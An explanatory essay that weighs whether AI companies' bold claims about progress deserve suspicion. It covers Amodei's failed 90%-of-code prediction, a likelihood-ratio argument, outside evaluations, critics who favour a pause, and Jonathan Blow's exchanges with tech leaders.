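AI companies do gain when investors and customers believe bold claims, so suspicion of them starts from a sound premise. *Vibe coding toward the incident horizon* (2026), a satirical essay, jokes that "AGI is always one year away", close enough to attract money but never close enough to test. Liao (2026), a games journalist, makes the point seriously in *Developers debunk A.I. hype and never-before-published Lego, Star Wars interviews*, writing that those raising the alarm about AI coding had "all the wrong incentives" for people to take their claims at face value.

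The next premise is that companies act on this incentive, and at least one bold claim has failed. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *Yes AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* calls this "definitively false" and estimates that AI wrote about 40% of all code generated and 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. But the same piece quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who had bet against the prediction at the time, as seeing no benefit to Anthropic in such hype unless Amodei believed it. The failure doesn't show that the prediction was salesmanship, because sincere overconfidence can produce a false prediction just as easily.

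Neither premise implies that a particular claim is false. Hearing a claim multiplies the odds that it is true by P(company makes the claim | true) / P(company makes the claim | false). If a company would say AGI is near whether or not it was, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. An outsider should then ignore the announcement and look at other evidence, not conclude the opposite. The same applies to critics. Thekla's promise of no AI content may win it customers, but that doesn't make Blow's dislike of AI insincere or mistaken.

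Independent evidence supports some of the companies' bold claims and undermines others. The supporting evidence includes a Riemann proof checked by mathematicians outside Anthropic and an estimate of Anthropic's speed by METR, an outside evaluator. However, METR needed the company's cooperation, and some of the evidence on uplift comes from employees. Epoch's work tests count against the companies, since no model met Epoch's employee standard.

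Several of the companies' harshest critics also expect fast progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, rejects Amodei's view that pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible and an international agreement, because a year or two would not be enough to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei opens with stories of AI's great potential and asserts, without arguing for it, that things can turn out well. These critics accuse a company of overselling safety and benefits, while skeptics like Liao suspect companies of overselling what AI can do. The two complaints have almost opposite implications for how worried people should be.

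In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concedes that commercial incentives can make the risks worse and calls for slower progress. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf also doubts Amodei's comparison of outside monitors to bank regulators, since regulators can impose serious penalties. Karpf's objections are a good reason not to leave safety to the companies, whether AGI is two years away or forty.

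### Has Blow debated any of these people?

There is no known direct exchange between Blow and AI safety researchers or forecasters. He was replying to Marc Andreessen in his 2022 post and to Sam Altman in his 2026 post.

A programmer who thinks agents write bad code and a safety researcher who thinks agents may soon be dangerously capable could still both object to a company running code that no person has checked. They might disagree, though, about what to expect from the next model.
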